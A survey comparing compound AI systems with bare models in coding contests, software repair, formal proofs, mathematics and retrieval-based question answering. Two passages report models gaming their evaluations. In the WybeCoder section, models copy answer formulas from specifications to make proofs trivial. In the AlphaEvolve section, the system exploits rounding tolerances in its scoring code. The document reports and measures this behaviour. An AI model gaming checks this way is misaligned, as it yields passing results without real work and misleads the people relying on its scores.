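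A newer NVIDIA system, GenCorrect, makes better use of each submission by feeding the olympiad grader's score for each subtask back to the model. It works in five rounds, which use up the 50 submissions. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the harness submits ten that differ from one another as much as possible. The next round's prompt includes the best scores so far and three earlier programs with complementary strengths.

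Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, measured the effects of training and GenCorrect separately. With one sample, the small Nemotron-3-Nano scored 130 on the 2025 olympiad. Training on contest problems raised this to 291, and adding GenCorrect raised it to 468, so GenCorrect added slightly more than training did. The table shows the gain from GenCorrect for three models on the same olympiad. The CC models were trained for contests.

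| Model | One sample | With the system | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 244 | 447 | GenCluster |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-CC | 291 | 468 | GenCorrect |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC | 304 | 502 | GenCorrect |

Each model's score rose from far below the gold cutoff to above it. The comparison in the gpt-oss-120b row is looser than the others because its one-sample score comes from Ficek and colleagues' later tests.

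Nano-CC uses only 3 billion parameters for each token, but with GenCorrect it also beat the best open model in the study. It scored 72 points higher than GLM-5.2, which had the highest one-sample score of the open models, about 396. However, GenCorrect had a much larger budget, since it could write a thousand programs per problem and learn from the grader, while GLM-5.2 wrote one.

The feedback seems to matter mainly because submissions are scarce. If the grader could mark 200 independent samples from Nano-CC, they would score 461, almost as much as GenCorrect's 468. GenCorrect reached its score with 50 submissions, though it could generate five times as many programs. Ultra-CC, the larger model, made better use of the feedback. It trailed Nano-CC by 344 to 361 after the first round but finished 34 points ahead.

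In August 2026 Ficek and colleagues ran a version of Ultra-CC during the olympiad itself, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants. It scored 535.4 points. The best of the nearly 400 human contestants, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). As far as Ficek and colleagues know, no AI system had previously outscored the top human on an olympiad problem set. However, the system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, which gave it computing power the contestants did not have.

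For the live run, the team used a compressed configuration of the model that generated tokens 3.7 times as fast but lowered its one-sample score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%. They judged that having more programs to choose from would be worth the loss. They also expanded the final round from 200 programs to 1,000 and added a selection step based on GenCluster. It is unclear how much these changes helped, because the live score was within the normal range of the standard version of GenCorrect. In five runs after the contest, that version averaged 521.7, with scores from 495.0 to 545.8.

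### How the leading entries worked

According to company disclosures, the leading contest entries of 2025 and 2026 were compound systems, although most were much simpler than o1-ioi. Companies nevertheless often present contest victories as the work of a model.

OpenAI's system scored 533 at the 2025 olympiad, which would have placed it sixth among the human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), several general-purpose models wrote programs, and a light harness chose among these programs using another model and a basic heuristic. OpenAI had not trained any of the models specifically for the contest.

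The world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) were held the next month. University teams face 12 problems and earn credit only for complete solutions. OpenAI's entry solved all 12, one more than the best human team. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the entry used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever". Rohaninejad also said that GPT-5 and an experimental model both wrote solutions and that the experimental model chose which to submit. The models could also compile and run their programs. The entry was therefore still a system with two generators, a selector and a code executor, although it had no harness built specially for the contest. It solved 11 problems on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest.

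Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals, including one that no university team had solved. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, write that several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, ran code and tests, and then revised their work based on all the attempts.

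By 2026, AI systems were beating top human programmers by large margins. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals, which invites some of the world's best competitive programmers, OpenAI's entry solved all five problems in the algorithm division and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, described the entry as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computation, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports. The system failed several times on two problems and needed about three hours to solve the first of them. OpenAI also won the heuristic division, where programs compete for the best score on an open-ended task, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

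Sakana AI had earlier won another contest of that kind, AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, against 804 human entrants. Its agent used models from several companies and found an algorithm that beat the one the problem setters had in mind.

None of these companies published the score of a single call to the same model, so their wins do not show how much the surrounding system contributed. But teams with access to the strongest models still thought extra sampling, selection or code execution was worth adding. After the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI's Noam Brown suggested that within a year the model alone might outperform any harness his team could build. The AtCoder entry a year later still used a small harness.

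### Repairing real software

A contest problem fits on a few pages and calls for one new program. A bug report may describe only a symptom, such as a wrong date in an exported file, without saying which of several thousand files contains the fault. The project is often too large to fit in a model's input. Fixing the bug requires searching the code, reading the relevant parts, reproducing the fault, editing the files, and running the tests to check that the repair broke nothing else, and a model needs a harness for nearly all of these steps.

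SWE-bench, the source of the GitHub issues in the repeated-sampling experiments, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The system receives an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and must produce a patch (a set of edits to the files). The patch must then pass tests that the system has not seen, some that failed before the maintainers' own fix and passed after it, and others that passed both before and after. SWE-bench therefore measures whether a patch passes these tests, not whether the code is readable or whether the maintainers would accept it.

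Some of the original SWE-bench tasks also had vague descriptions or tests so specific that they rejected correct fixes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks that people checked for these faults.

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) studied how much the commands available to a model affect its performance. They reasoned that language models, like human programmers, would work better with tools designed for them. Their harness let the model view a file 100 lines at a time, search the project and get a short list of matches, and edit a range of lines. If an edit contained a syntax error, the harness rejected it and returned an error message.

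GPT-4 Turbo solved 12.5% of SWE-bench problems with this harness, and 1.3% when a retriever picked out likely files and the model wrote a patch in one call. Even the weaker setup included a retriever, because without one the model would have had to guess what the code looked like.

The details of the interface had large effects too. On the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, the same model solved 18.0% with SWE-agent's commands and 11.0% with an ordinary Linux command line. Showing the model whole files instead of 100 lines cut SWE-agent's rate to 12.7%. A search tool that displayed matches one at a time lowered it to 12.0%, below the 15.7% the model managed with no special search tool, because the model tended to step through every match. The gap between SWE-agent and the ordinary command line is 21 tasks, but a gap of three points is only nine tasks, so the smaller differences could be chance.

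A model can sometimes repair software better by following a fixed procedure than by choosing its own next step. In *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024), the model first narrows the search from files to functions to particular lines, then writes several possible patches. The system runs the project's existing tests and a new test the model wrote to reproduce the bug, and picks a patch by majority vote among those that do best. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at about $0.70 per issue. SWE-agent solved about 18% with the same model and cost more.

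The models of 2024 needed access to the code and a way to test patches, but they did not yet gain much from deciding what to do next. A fixed procedure avoided the poor decisions they made when choosing their own steps. That advantage could easily shrink as models get better at planning, so Agentless is not a lasting argument against agents.

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* shows how closely the model and the harness depend on each other. OpenAI ran o1-preview, its first reasoning model, inside Agentless because the model had not been trained to edit files or run code. On SWE-bench Verified, with up to five tries at producing a patch, o1-preview scored 8.1 points higher than GPT-4o, o1 scored 8.6 points higher than o1-preview, and o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1. These gains come from changing the model, but every score is for a model running in a harness. For this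 kind of task, the practical comparison is between harnesses, since a bare model is hardly competitive.

### A proof checker in the loop

A proof can cover every input a program might receive, while tests cover only some. In *WybeCoder*, Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) had models write programs along with proofs that the programs meet a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the output must satisfy.

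Most everyday programs change variables inside loops, which makes them awkward to prove correct. The proof needs invariants, statements that remain true each time the loop repeats. For a loop that adds up a list, an invariant might be that the running total equals the sum of the items read so far. In WybeCoder, the model writes the program and its invariants, and other software generates claims that, if proved, would show the program is correct. An automatic solver handles the routine claims, and the model tries to prove the rest in Lean, using the error messages from failed attempts. If a claim looks impossible to prove, the model can change the program or its invariants.

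Gloeckle and colleagues compared two ways of organising this. In the sequential design, one agent keeps revising the program and proof, and several independent copies of that agent may try the same task. In the multi-agent design, separate agents work on the claims in parallel, and the system keeps whatever they have proved when the program changes. The table gives the share of tasks solved on Verina, a benchmark of programs to write and prove correct. A task also counts as solved if a system proved that no program could meet the specification.

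| Model | Sequential agents | Multi-agent system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

The simpler sequential agents outperformed the multi-agent system with three of the four models, even though the multi-agent system could make up to twice as many calls. On a second benchmark, Clever-Loom, the sequential agents again did better with every model except Gemini.

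However, the multi-agent system made better use of a long run. Using GPT-5 on Clever-Loom, Gloeckle and colleagues tested whether extra calls helped more in one copy of a system or in two independent copies. Starting a second copy of the sequential agent became the better choice after only 22 calls, while a single copy of the multi-agent system remained better up to about 1,200 calls. This is probably because a sequential agent can get stuck on a bad approach, so a fresh start helps, whereas the multi-agent system can build on claims it has already proved and would lose them by starting again.

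With GPT-5, the multi-agent system still solved less of Clever-Loom than the sequential agents at the largest budgets tested (46.6% against 53.8%). But sharing partial results may help with problems too long for any single attempt. The multi-agent system used 357 subagents running Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a verified version of Heapsort, a sorting algorithm that textbooks treat as difficult to prove correct. People had first divided the algorithm into three parts and written a specification for each.

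A proof checker guarantees only that a program matches its specification, and models exploited this. Some specifications in Verina contain a formula that computes the answer, so a model could copy the formula into its program and make the proof trivial. The multi-agent system with GPT-5 solved 75.1% of the tasks when it was allowed to do this, and 51.9% after Gloeckle and colleagues added a language-model judge to reject programs that merely wrapped such a formula. All the scores in the table were measured with this judge. Harmonic, a company that builds theorem-proving AI, has reported 96.8% on Verina, but Gloeckle and colleagues could not tell how much of that came from copied formulas.

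## Do they beat bare models at mathematics?

Compound systems have also beaten the models inside them at mathematics. The clearest evidence comes from 2023 to 2025, when researchers tested the same models with and without a system. The 2026 results are far greater achievements but weaker evidence about systems, because the companies behind them did not publish what the same models could do alone.

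### What a proof checker does

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. For example, a number is even in Lean if it equals r + r for some r. To prove that the sum of two even numbers, a = m + m and b = n + n, is even, you have to give a number r and show that a + b = r + r. The kernel accepts a proof that uses r = m + n, because the equation then follows from the rules of addition, but rejects one that uses r = m × n.

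Larger programs help people and models write these steps. Bugs in those programs do little harm, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. If the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however anyone found the proof (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). This is why f in the earlier verifier formula is almost zero for Lean.

The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Lean's conventions make mistakes easy. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing by zero gives zero. A careless translation of a hard conjecture can be trivially true, and a model searching for a proof may well find the trivial one. This is less of a worry for famous problems. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement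 of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year before anyone had a proof of it. The statement is part of Mathlib, the community's shared library of formal mathematics.

Formal proofs are also long. The de Bruijn factor is the ratio of a formal proof's length to that of the human proof, and according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), it is probably very large in theoretical computer science. The blog also cites the mathematician Terence Tao, who needed a team of volunteers to put one of his own proofs into Lean. Until models could write Lean well, this labour made it impractical to check most mathematics with a proof checker.

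### Proposing constructions to a geometry engine

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry uses a narrower checker, a symbolic engine for plane geometry. The engine applies rules, such as those for congruent triangles, to the known facts until nothing new follows. But it can't add a point or a line to the diagram, which hard problems often need. Trinh, Wu and colleagues trained a small language model to suggest these additions (*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, 2024). The system alternates between the engine and the model in a loop.

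1. The engine derives everything it can from the premises. If the desired conclusion is among the results, the problem is solved.
2. Otherwise the language model proposes a construction, such as the midpoint of a side.
3. The engine adds the new object to the diagram and derives everything it can again.
4. The loop continues until the engine reaches the conclusion or the search runs out of budget. The system keeps up to 512 promising sequences of constructions going at once.

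Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. If the engine can't find a proof, the model can propose adding D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have three pairs of equal sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles at B and C are equal.

The training data came from the engine itself, which derived facts from random diagrams. The researchers traced each fact back to the premises it needed. If the proof used an object that the theorem's statement did not mention, that object became an example of a useful construction. This produced about 100 million theorems without any human proofs, and some nine million of them needed a construction.

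Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO), the yearly contest for secondary-school students.

| Solver | Problems solved, of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 |

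GPT-4 solved no problems alone and 15 when combined with the engine. Nearly all of that gain came from the engine, which could solve 14 without any language model. AlphaGeometry's specially trained language model added 11 problems to the engine's total, so both parts mattered in that system. That model has no standalone score for comparison because it was trained to suggest constructions and relied on the engine to complete the proofs.

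### Searching for proofs in Lean

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, extended this approach to algebra and number theory by using Lean to check proofs. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe first using a language model to translate about a million problems into roughly 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations were inaccurate, but the system could still practise on those it could prove or disprove.

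At each point in a proof, AlphaProof's network receives what remains to be proved, suggests several next steps and estimates how much work each would leave. Lean carries out the steps, rejects invalid ones and returns the remaining goals. A tree search, similar to the one in DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, then explores the promising branches more heavily. The network trains on completed proofs, which makes it better at guiding the next search.

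For the hardest problems, the system also generates many variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trains on them before trying the original again. The network's weights therefore change while it is working on a single problem, which makes it hard to separate training compute from inference compute.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 olympiad, including one that only five human contestants solved completely. A newer version of AlphaGeometry solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

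More search clearly helped. On a set of past olympiad problems, AlphaProof solved about a third with two minutes of computation per problem on one of Google's chips. It solved about 44% with twelve hours, and about 58% with the extra training on variants. These figures measure what more computation added to a system that already had Lean and tree search, and they don't include a score for the network writing a whole proof in one attempt.

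### Evolving programs against a score

Solving many open problems means finding an object, such as a larger set or a faster procedure, and a computer can measure how good a proposed object is. In FunSearch, a language model writes programs that build the object, and an evaluator scores the results. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied FunSearch to the cap set problem. The goal is to find the largest collection of points in an n-dimensional grid, with three values in each direction, such that no three lie on a line.

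A person writes most of the program, which goes through the points in order and keeps each one that doesn't complete a line. The model writes the function that determines the order. FunSearch gives the model two earlier versions, one better than the other, and prompts it for an improved one. The evaluator runs the resulting program and measures the size of the set it builds. Valid programs go into a database, and those with higher scores are more likely to appear in later prompts. The database keeps separate populations and periodically replaces the worst of them, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one idea.

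FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions after around a million samples. The previous record was 496. Its model was an ordinary 2023 code model, and most of the programs it wrote were useless. This weak generator was good enough because the evaluator could discard useless programs without error and with little computation.

AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, can edit whole files of code instead of a single function, and needs thousands of samples rather than millions. It uses a fast Gemini model to generate many ideas and a stronger one to make occasional, better suggestions. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tested it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and improved on it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Volker Strassen's 1969 method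 needs 49.

Novikov and colleagues also tested the same models without evolution, repeatedly giving them the same starting program. On matrix multiplication and a sphere-arrangement problem, this did clearly worse than the full system for the same amount of computation. Removing the extra context from the prompts, or using only the small model, also worsened the results. The full system's advantage therefore came partly from building on earlier attempts, as well as from making many.

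These systems depend on an evaluator that is hard to cheat. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring code, such as a tolerance for rounding errors. AlphaEvolve also doesn't produce proofs, so when it finds a record-setting construction, it can't show that nothing better exists.

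### The 2025 olympiad

A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, enough for gold. Both used general language models that wrote their proofs in English within the contestants' time limits, without using Lean or having the problems translated by hand. Official coordinators graded Google's entry, while former medallists graded OpenAI's. Harmonic, a theorem-proving company, also solved five problems, with proofs in Lean.

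Neither entry was a single call to a bare model, although the laboratories called them models. Google's Gemini Deep Think explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and combined them before answering. Google had also given it a collection of good solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. OpenAI's Noam Brown later said that his team had used multi-agent methods to run more computation in parallel. Neither company published a score without these additions, so we cannot tell from the medals how much the additions contributed.

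Huang and Yang (2025) offer a better comparison in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. They used commercially available models, each as both solver and verifier.

1. The solver writes a proof, with instructions to value rigour above reaching an answer.
2. It then reviews and improves its own draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens on thinking in one call, which Huang and Yang considered too few for an olympiad problem, so this step also gives it a second budget.
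3. The verifier goes through the proof line by line and writes a report. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from steps that may be right but lack a full justification.
4. The solver revises the proof in response to the report, and the verifier checks it again.
5. The system accepts a proof that passes five checks in a row. If serious problems persist through ten rounds, it discards the proof and starts again.

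MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, measured the baseline using best-of-32 sampling. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem, then judged them against one another to choose which to submit.

| Model | Best of 32 | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.6% | 85.7% |
| Grok 4 | 21.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5 | 38.1% | 85.7% |

With the pipeline, every model solved five of the six problems. The best-of-32 baseline was already a compound system, since it sampled and selected, so the pipeline's advantage over a single call was probably even larger. Best-of-32 can only return one of 32 first drafts. If every draft has a gap in the same difficult step, better selection won't help, but a solver that receives a report on the gap can try to fill it.

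The same model ran all five checks, so they were probably far from independent, but they worked much better than one would expect from the language-model judges in the MATH-500 experiments. One reason may be that the verifier had to name a specific fault rather than just give a verdict, so the solver had something to dispute or repair.

The two sides of this comparison did not have matched budgets, and the pipeline could keep working on a problem until it had a proof that passed. Huang and Yang judged their own system's proofs, while MathArena's graders marked the baseline. The test also had only six problems. Even so, the gap is far too large for differences in marking to explain, and it appears with models from three companies. The experiment shows that these models had much more ability than their first drafts revealed. It doesn't settle whether using that ability requires a purpose-built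 pipeline, because the laboratories solved the same five problems with models trained to reason for longer.

### From contests to open problems

Proofs in ordinary language are hard to check when nobody knows the answer in advance. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems chosen by specialists. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) states that it was hard to tell whether such answers were correct without expert review. Later that year an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing belief about the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI reported that outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

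Lean soon took over much of this checking. OpenAI next published solutions to ten open problems from an early version of its Astra model. According to its statement, reprinted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find all ten cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model put each argument into Lean afterwards. Lean confirmed the proofs, but Astra seems to have searched for the ideas without it, whereas AlphaProof had relied on Lean at every step of its search.

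OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an "internal OpenAI system" had settled a question about fluids that had been open for some 90 years. The proof shows that a smooth flow obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked on it over 88 hours, which is 880,000 agent-hours if they all ran throughout.

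On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Almost all came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI estimated in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. It supplied Lean proofs for many but not all of the results.

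The October release is the strongest evidence so far that a model can do research mathematics without an elaborate system built around it. The model still worked as an agent, so this isn't quite evidence about a bare model. The contrast with Navier–Stokes also doesn't show that the harder problem needed 10,000 agents. Testing that would require giving the same problem to one agent with a comparable budget.

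### Local smoothing and the Fourier transform

Christopher Sogge's 1991 local smoothing conjecture says that although a wave can become extremely concentrated at one instant, it will be much less concentrated at a typical instant. If true, it also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle to point in every direction. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case of local smoothing in 2019.

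An OpenAI model proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and by the next day the company had a Lean version, which confirmed the proof. The key step was a new auxiliary differential equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). Once it had the proof, OpenAI contacted outside experts to help other mathematicians understand it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

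OpenAI's result on the Fourier transform followed in November. The transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, and the standard method, from 1965, takes about n log n operations for n samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) describes the new result, which has a machine-checked proof in Lean. In the usual mathematical model of such calculations, about n√(log n) operations are enough, and no method can use fewer. For a million samples, this reduces the factor multiplying n from about 20 (log n to base 2) to about 4.5, but constant factors could easily cancel that saving in practice.

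For either result, OpenAI did not report how the same model performed without its tools and extra computation. The results are therefore evidence of what the company's best models can do with ample resources, but they do not measure how much a system added.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude, which Anthropic had asked to attempt the hypothesis, failed to settle it but raised the proven lower bound on the share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The work was heavily agentic, taking two sessions and 31 million output tokens, and one session coordinated about 60 subagents. All of the roughly 650 ideas from the earlier session failed.

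On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for the related Dirichlet L-functions. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. The announcement makes it fairly clear who did what. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the right analogue of that setting. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including a decisive suggestion about how long a chain of transformations had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a result he built on, to 16 November.

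Human guidance therefore mattered much more here than in OpenAI's October release. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta Magazine for the same contrast between months of expert-guided work and results that mostly came from a single prompt. Nobody ran a parallel attempt with Claude but without Alpöge, or with both but without Lean, so we can't tell from the proof how much any one part contributed. A bare model could not even have written the proof out, because 17 million lines of Lean, at ten tokens a line, would come to 170 million tokens, far more than a model can produce in one call.

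Lean's role in getting the proof accepted is clearer. Alpöge had a prose version but chose not to publish it. It ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no group of referees could have checked in a reasonable time. The Lean version had 175,187 files and, as Maier reports, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas with no comments. Volunteers confirmed that it was correct in about a day.

Those checking the proof had to rule out several ways in which a formal proof can mislead. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, which rules out a quietly altered definition. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages,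 then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy containing only the raw proof, so malicious code hidden in the source files could not interfere. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

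Three days after the proof's release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end, which is a problem for anyone who wants to inspect how such a system reached its answer. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the argument, written with help from three companies' AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but relies on the Lean code to prove them.

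Much of the original length was unnecessary. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers could cut only about 8% by removing unused code, and that their shortened version never compiled. The final argument took up 6.6% of the code, and most of the rest built the mathematical tools it needed, many of them missing from Mathlib. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a complete rewrite of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it. It compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. By Jay's rough conversion, the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics.

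## Do they beat bare models at answering questions?

Compound systems usually beat bare models at answering questions too, but which system helps depends on why the model gets answers wrong. Retrieval mainly helps when the model lacks a fact, such as the result of an election held after its training data ends. Asking the model a hundred times would produce only guesses in that case. Repeated calls mainly help when the model has all the facts but reasons badly, as when an exam question lists a patient's symptoms and the model picks the wrong disease.

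The problems that sampling and retrieval help with overlap somewhat. Sampling can help with facts when a model recalls an obscure one on, say, one try in ten, and a retriever can supply worked examples that improve the model's reasoning. Medical diagnosis requires both finding out the facts of a case and interpreting them.

### How retrieval works

In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) built a typical four-step retrieval system over 609 news articles.

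1. The system cuts the documents into short chunks. Here it made 6,296 chunks of 256 tokens each.
2. An embedding model converts each chunk into a long list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings.
3. When a question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the system ranks the chunks by how closely their numbers match the question's.
4. The system puts the highest-ranked chunks, often ten of them, into the language model's input along with the question, and the model answers.

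This works well when one passage contains the answer and resembles the question, but less well when the answer depends on several passages. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory worker who asks what would happen if a robot took 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its safety limit is 200. The model needs the definition of the limit, a description of how the robot stops, and an account of how the control system treats the two. The retriever scores each chunk separately, so it may return several passages about the limit and none about the control system.

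Splitting documents into passages also removes context. A paragraph that begins "our method" is not much use to a model if the input doesn't identify the paper it came from.

### What a document is worth

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic System as Compressor*, measured how much documents help by calculating the probability that a model would write the reference answer, rather than by counting right and wrong answers. They used 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions typically need facts from two Wikipedia articles. They expressed the probability in bits (−log₂ of the probability), so a probability of 1/8 is three bits, and each one-bit decrease means the probability has doubled. The measure can therefore show that a component makes the reference answer more likely, even if the model would still get the question wrong.

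| Documents in the model's input | Average bits for the answer |
|---|---|
| No valid documents, as if retrieval had failed | 24.46 |
| Relevant documents | 6.17 |
| Distracting documents | 21.52 |
| Relevant and distracting documents together | 7.34 |

With relevant documents, the answer took fewer bits to encode on all 100 questions. The average reduction was 18.29 bits, which is equivalent to making an answer about 320,000 times as likely.

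The distracting documents shortened the code on 76 questions, probably because a passage on a similar topic still indicates what kind of answer to expect. They lengthened it on the other 24, since such a passage can also make a wrong name or date more likely. The largest increase was 11.6 bits, which makes the right answer about 3,000 times less likely. When the input also included the relevant documents, the distracting ones added only about one bit on average, so the model mostly used the relevant ones.

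Qin and Zhang chose the documents themselves, so the 18.29 bits are the benefit a perfect retriever would give on these questions. The measure also penalises differences in wording. If the reference answer is "America", a model that is much more likely to write "the United States" scores worse, even though both answers are correct. Qin and Zhang describe their experiments as small and exploratory.

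### Checking between searches

A single search by a real retriever often misses some of the relevant documents, especially when a question has many answers. The questions in QAMPARI, a collection of such questions, average about 14 answers each.

*RVR* (retrieve-verify-retrieve; Qian, Chen and Choi, 2026) addresses this by checking the results of one search before starting the next. A retriever first returns 100 passages from Wikipedia, and a language model marks each as relevant or irrelevant. The system adds a few of the relevant passages to the question and searches again, using a second retriever trained to find passages that help answer the question but differ from those already in the query. The final set of 100 contains the passages marked relevant, and results from the second search fill the remaining places.

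With the best of three retrievers, the share of questions for which the passages included every answer rose from 29.3% after one search to 33.7% after a second search that built on checked passages. The gain depended on the check. When the second search built on the top-ranked passages without checking them, the share fell to 28.5%.

The checker was not very accurate, since only about a third of the passages it approved contained an answer. A perfect checker would have raised the share to 36.3%. With the real checker, the gains levelled off after the second round of searching, but with a perfect one they continued through all five rounds Qian and colleagues tried.

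RVR also did better than two search agents, which write their own queries. One agent's share was 21.3%, and it took about 345 seconds per question. The other's was 27.0%, and it took about 42 seconds. RVR took less than nine. But the agents' developers had trained them mainly for questions with a single answer that takes several steps to reach, so they may well do better on those. All of these shares count an answer as found if it appears anywhere in a passage, so they don't measure whether a model reading the passages would include it in its reply.

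### Retrieval against very long inputs

Another way to avoid missing a passage is to skip the retriever and put every document in the model's input. This was rarely possible with early versions of GPT-3.5, which could take about 4,000 tokens. GPT-5.5 can take 1.05 million, enough for several long books.

Hamilton and colleagues compared retrieval with full-document input on 162 questions about using three workshop machines safely. Two small OpenAI models answered 73.1% of the questions correctly on average with all three manuals in the input, compared with 65.4% when a retriever selected passages by meaning. The smaller model scored higher with the full manuals (70.4%) than the larger one did with retrieval (67.3%).

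However, including the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question, so the result doesn't show how well a retriever would do with a larger budget, for example by searching several times or passing on more text. The eight extra points of accuracy are probably worth the money for a question about an emergency stop, but may not be for other uses.

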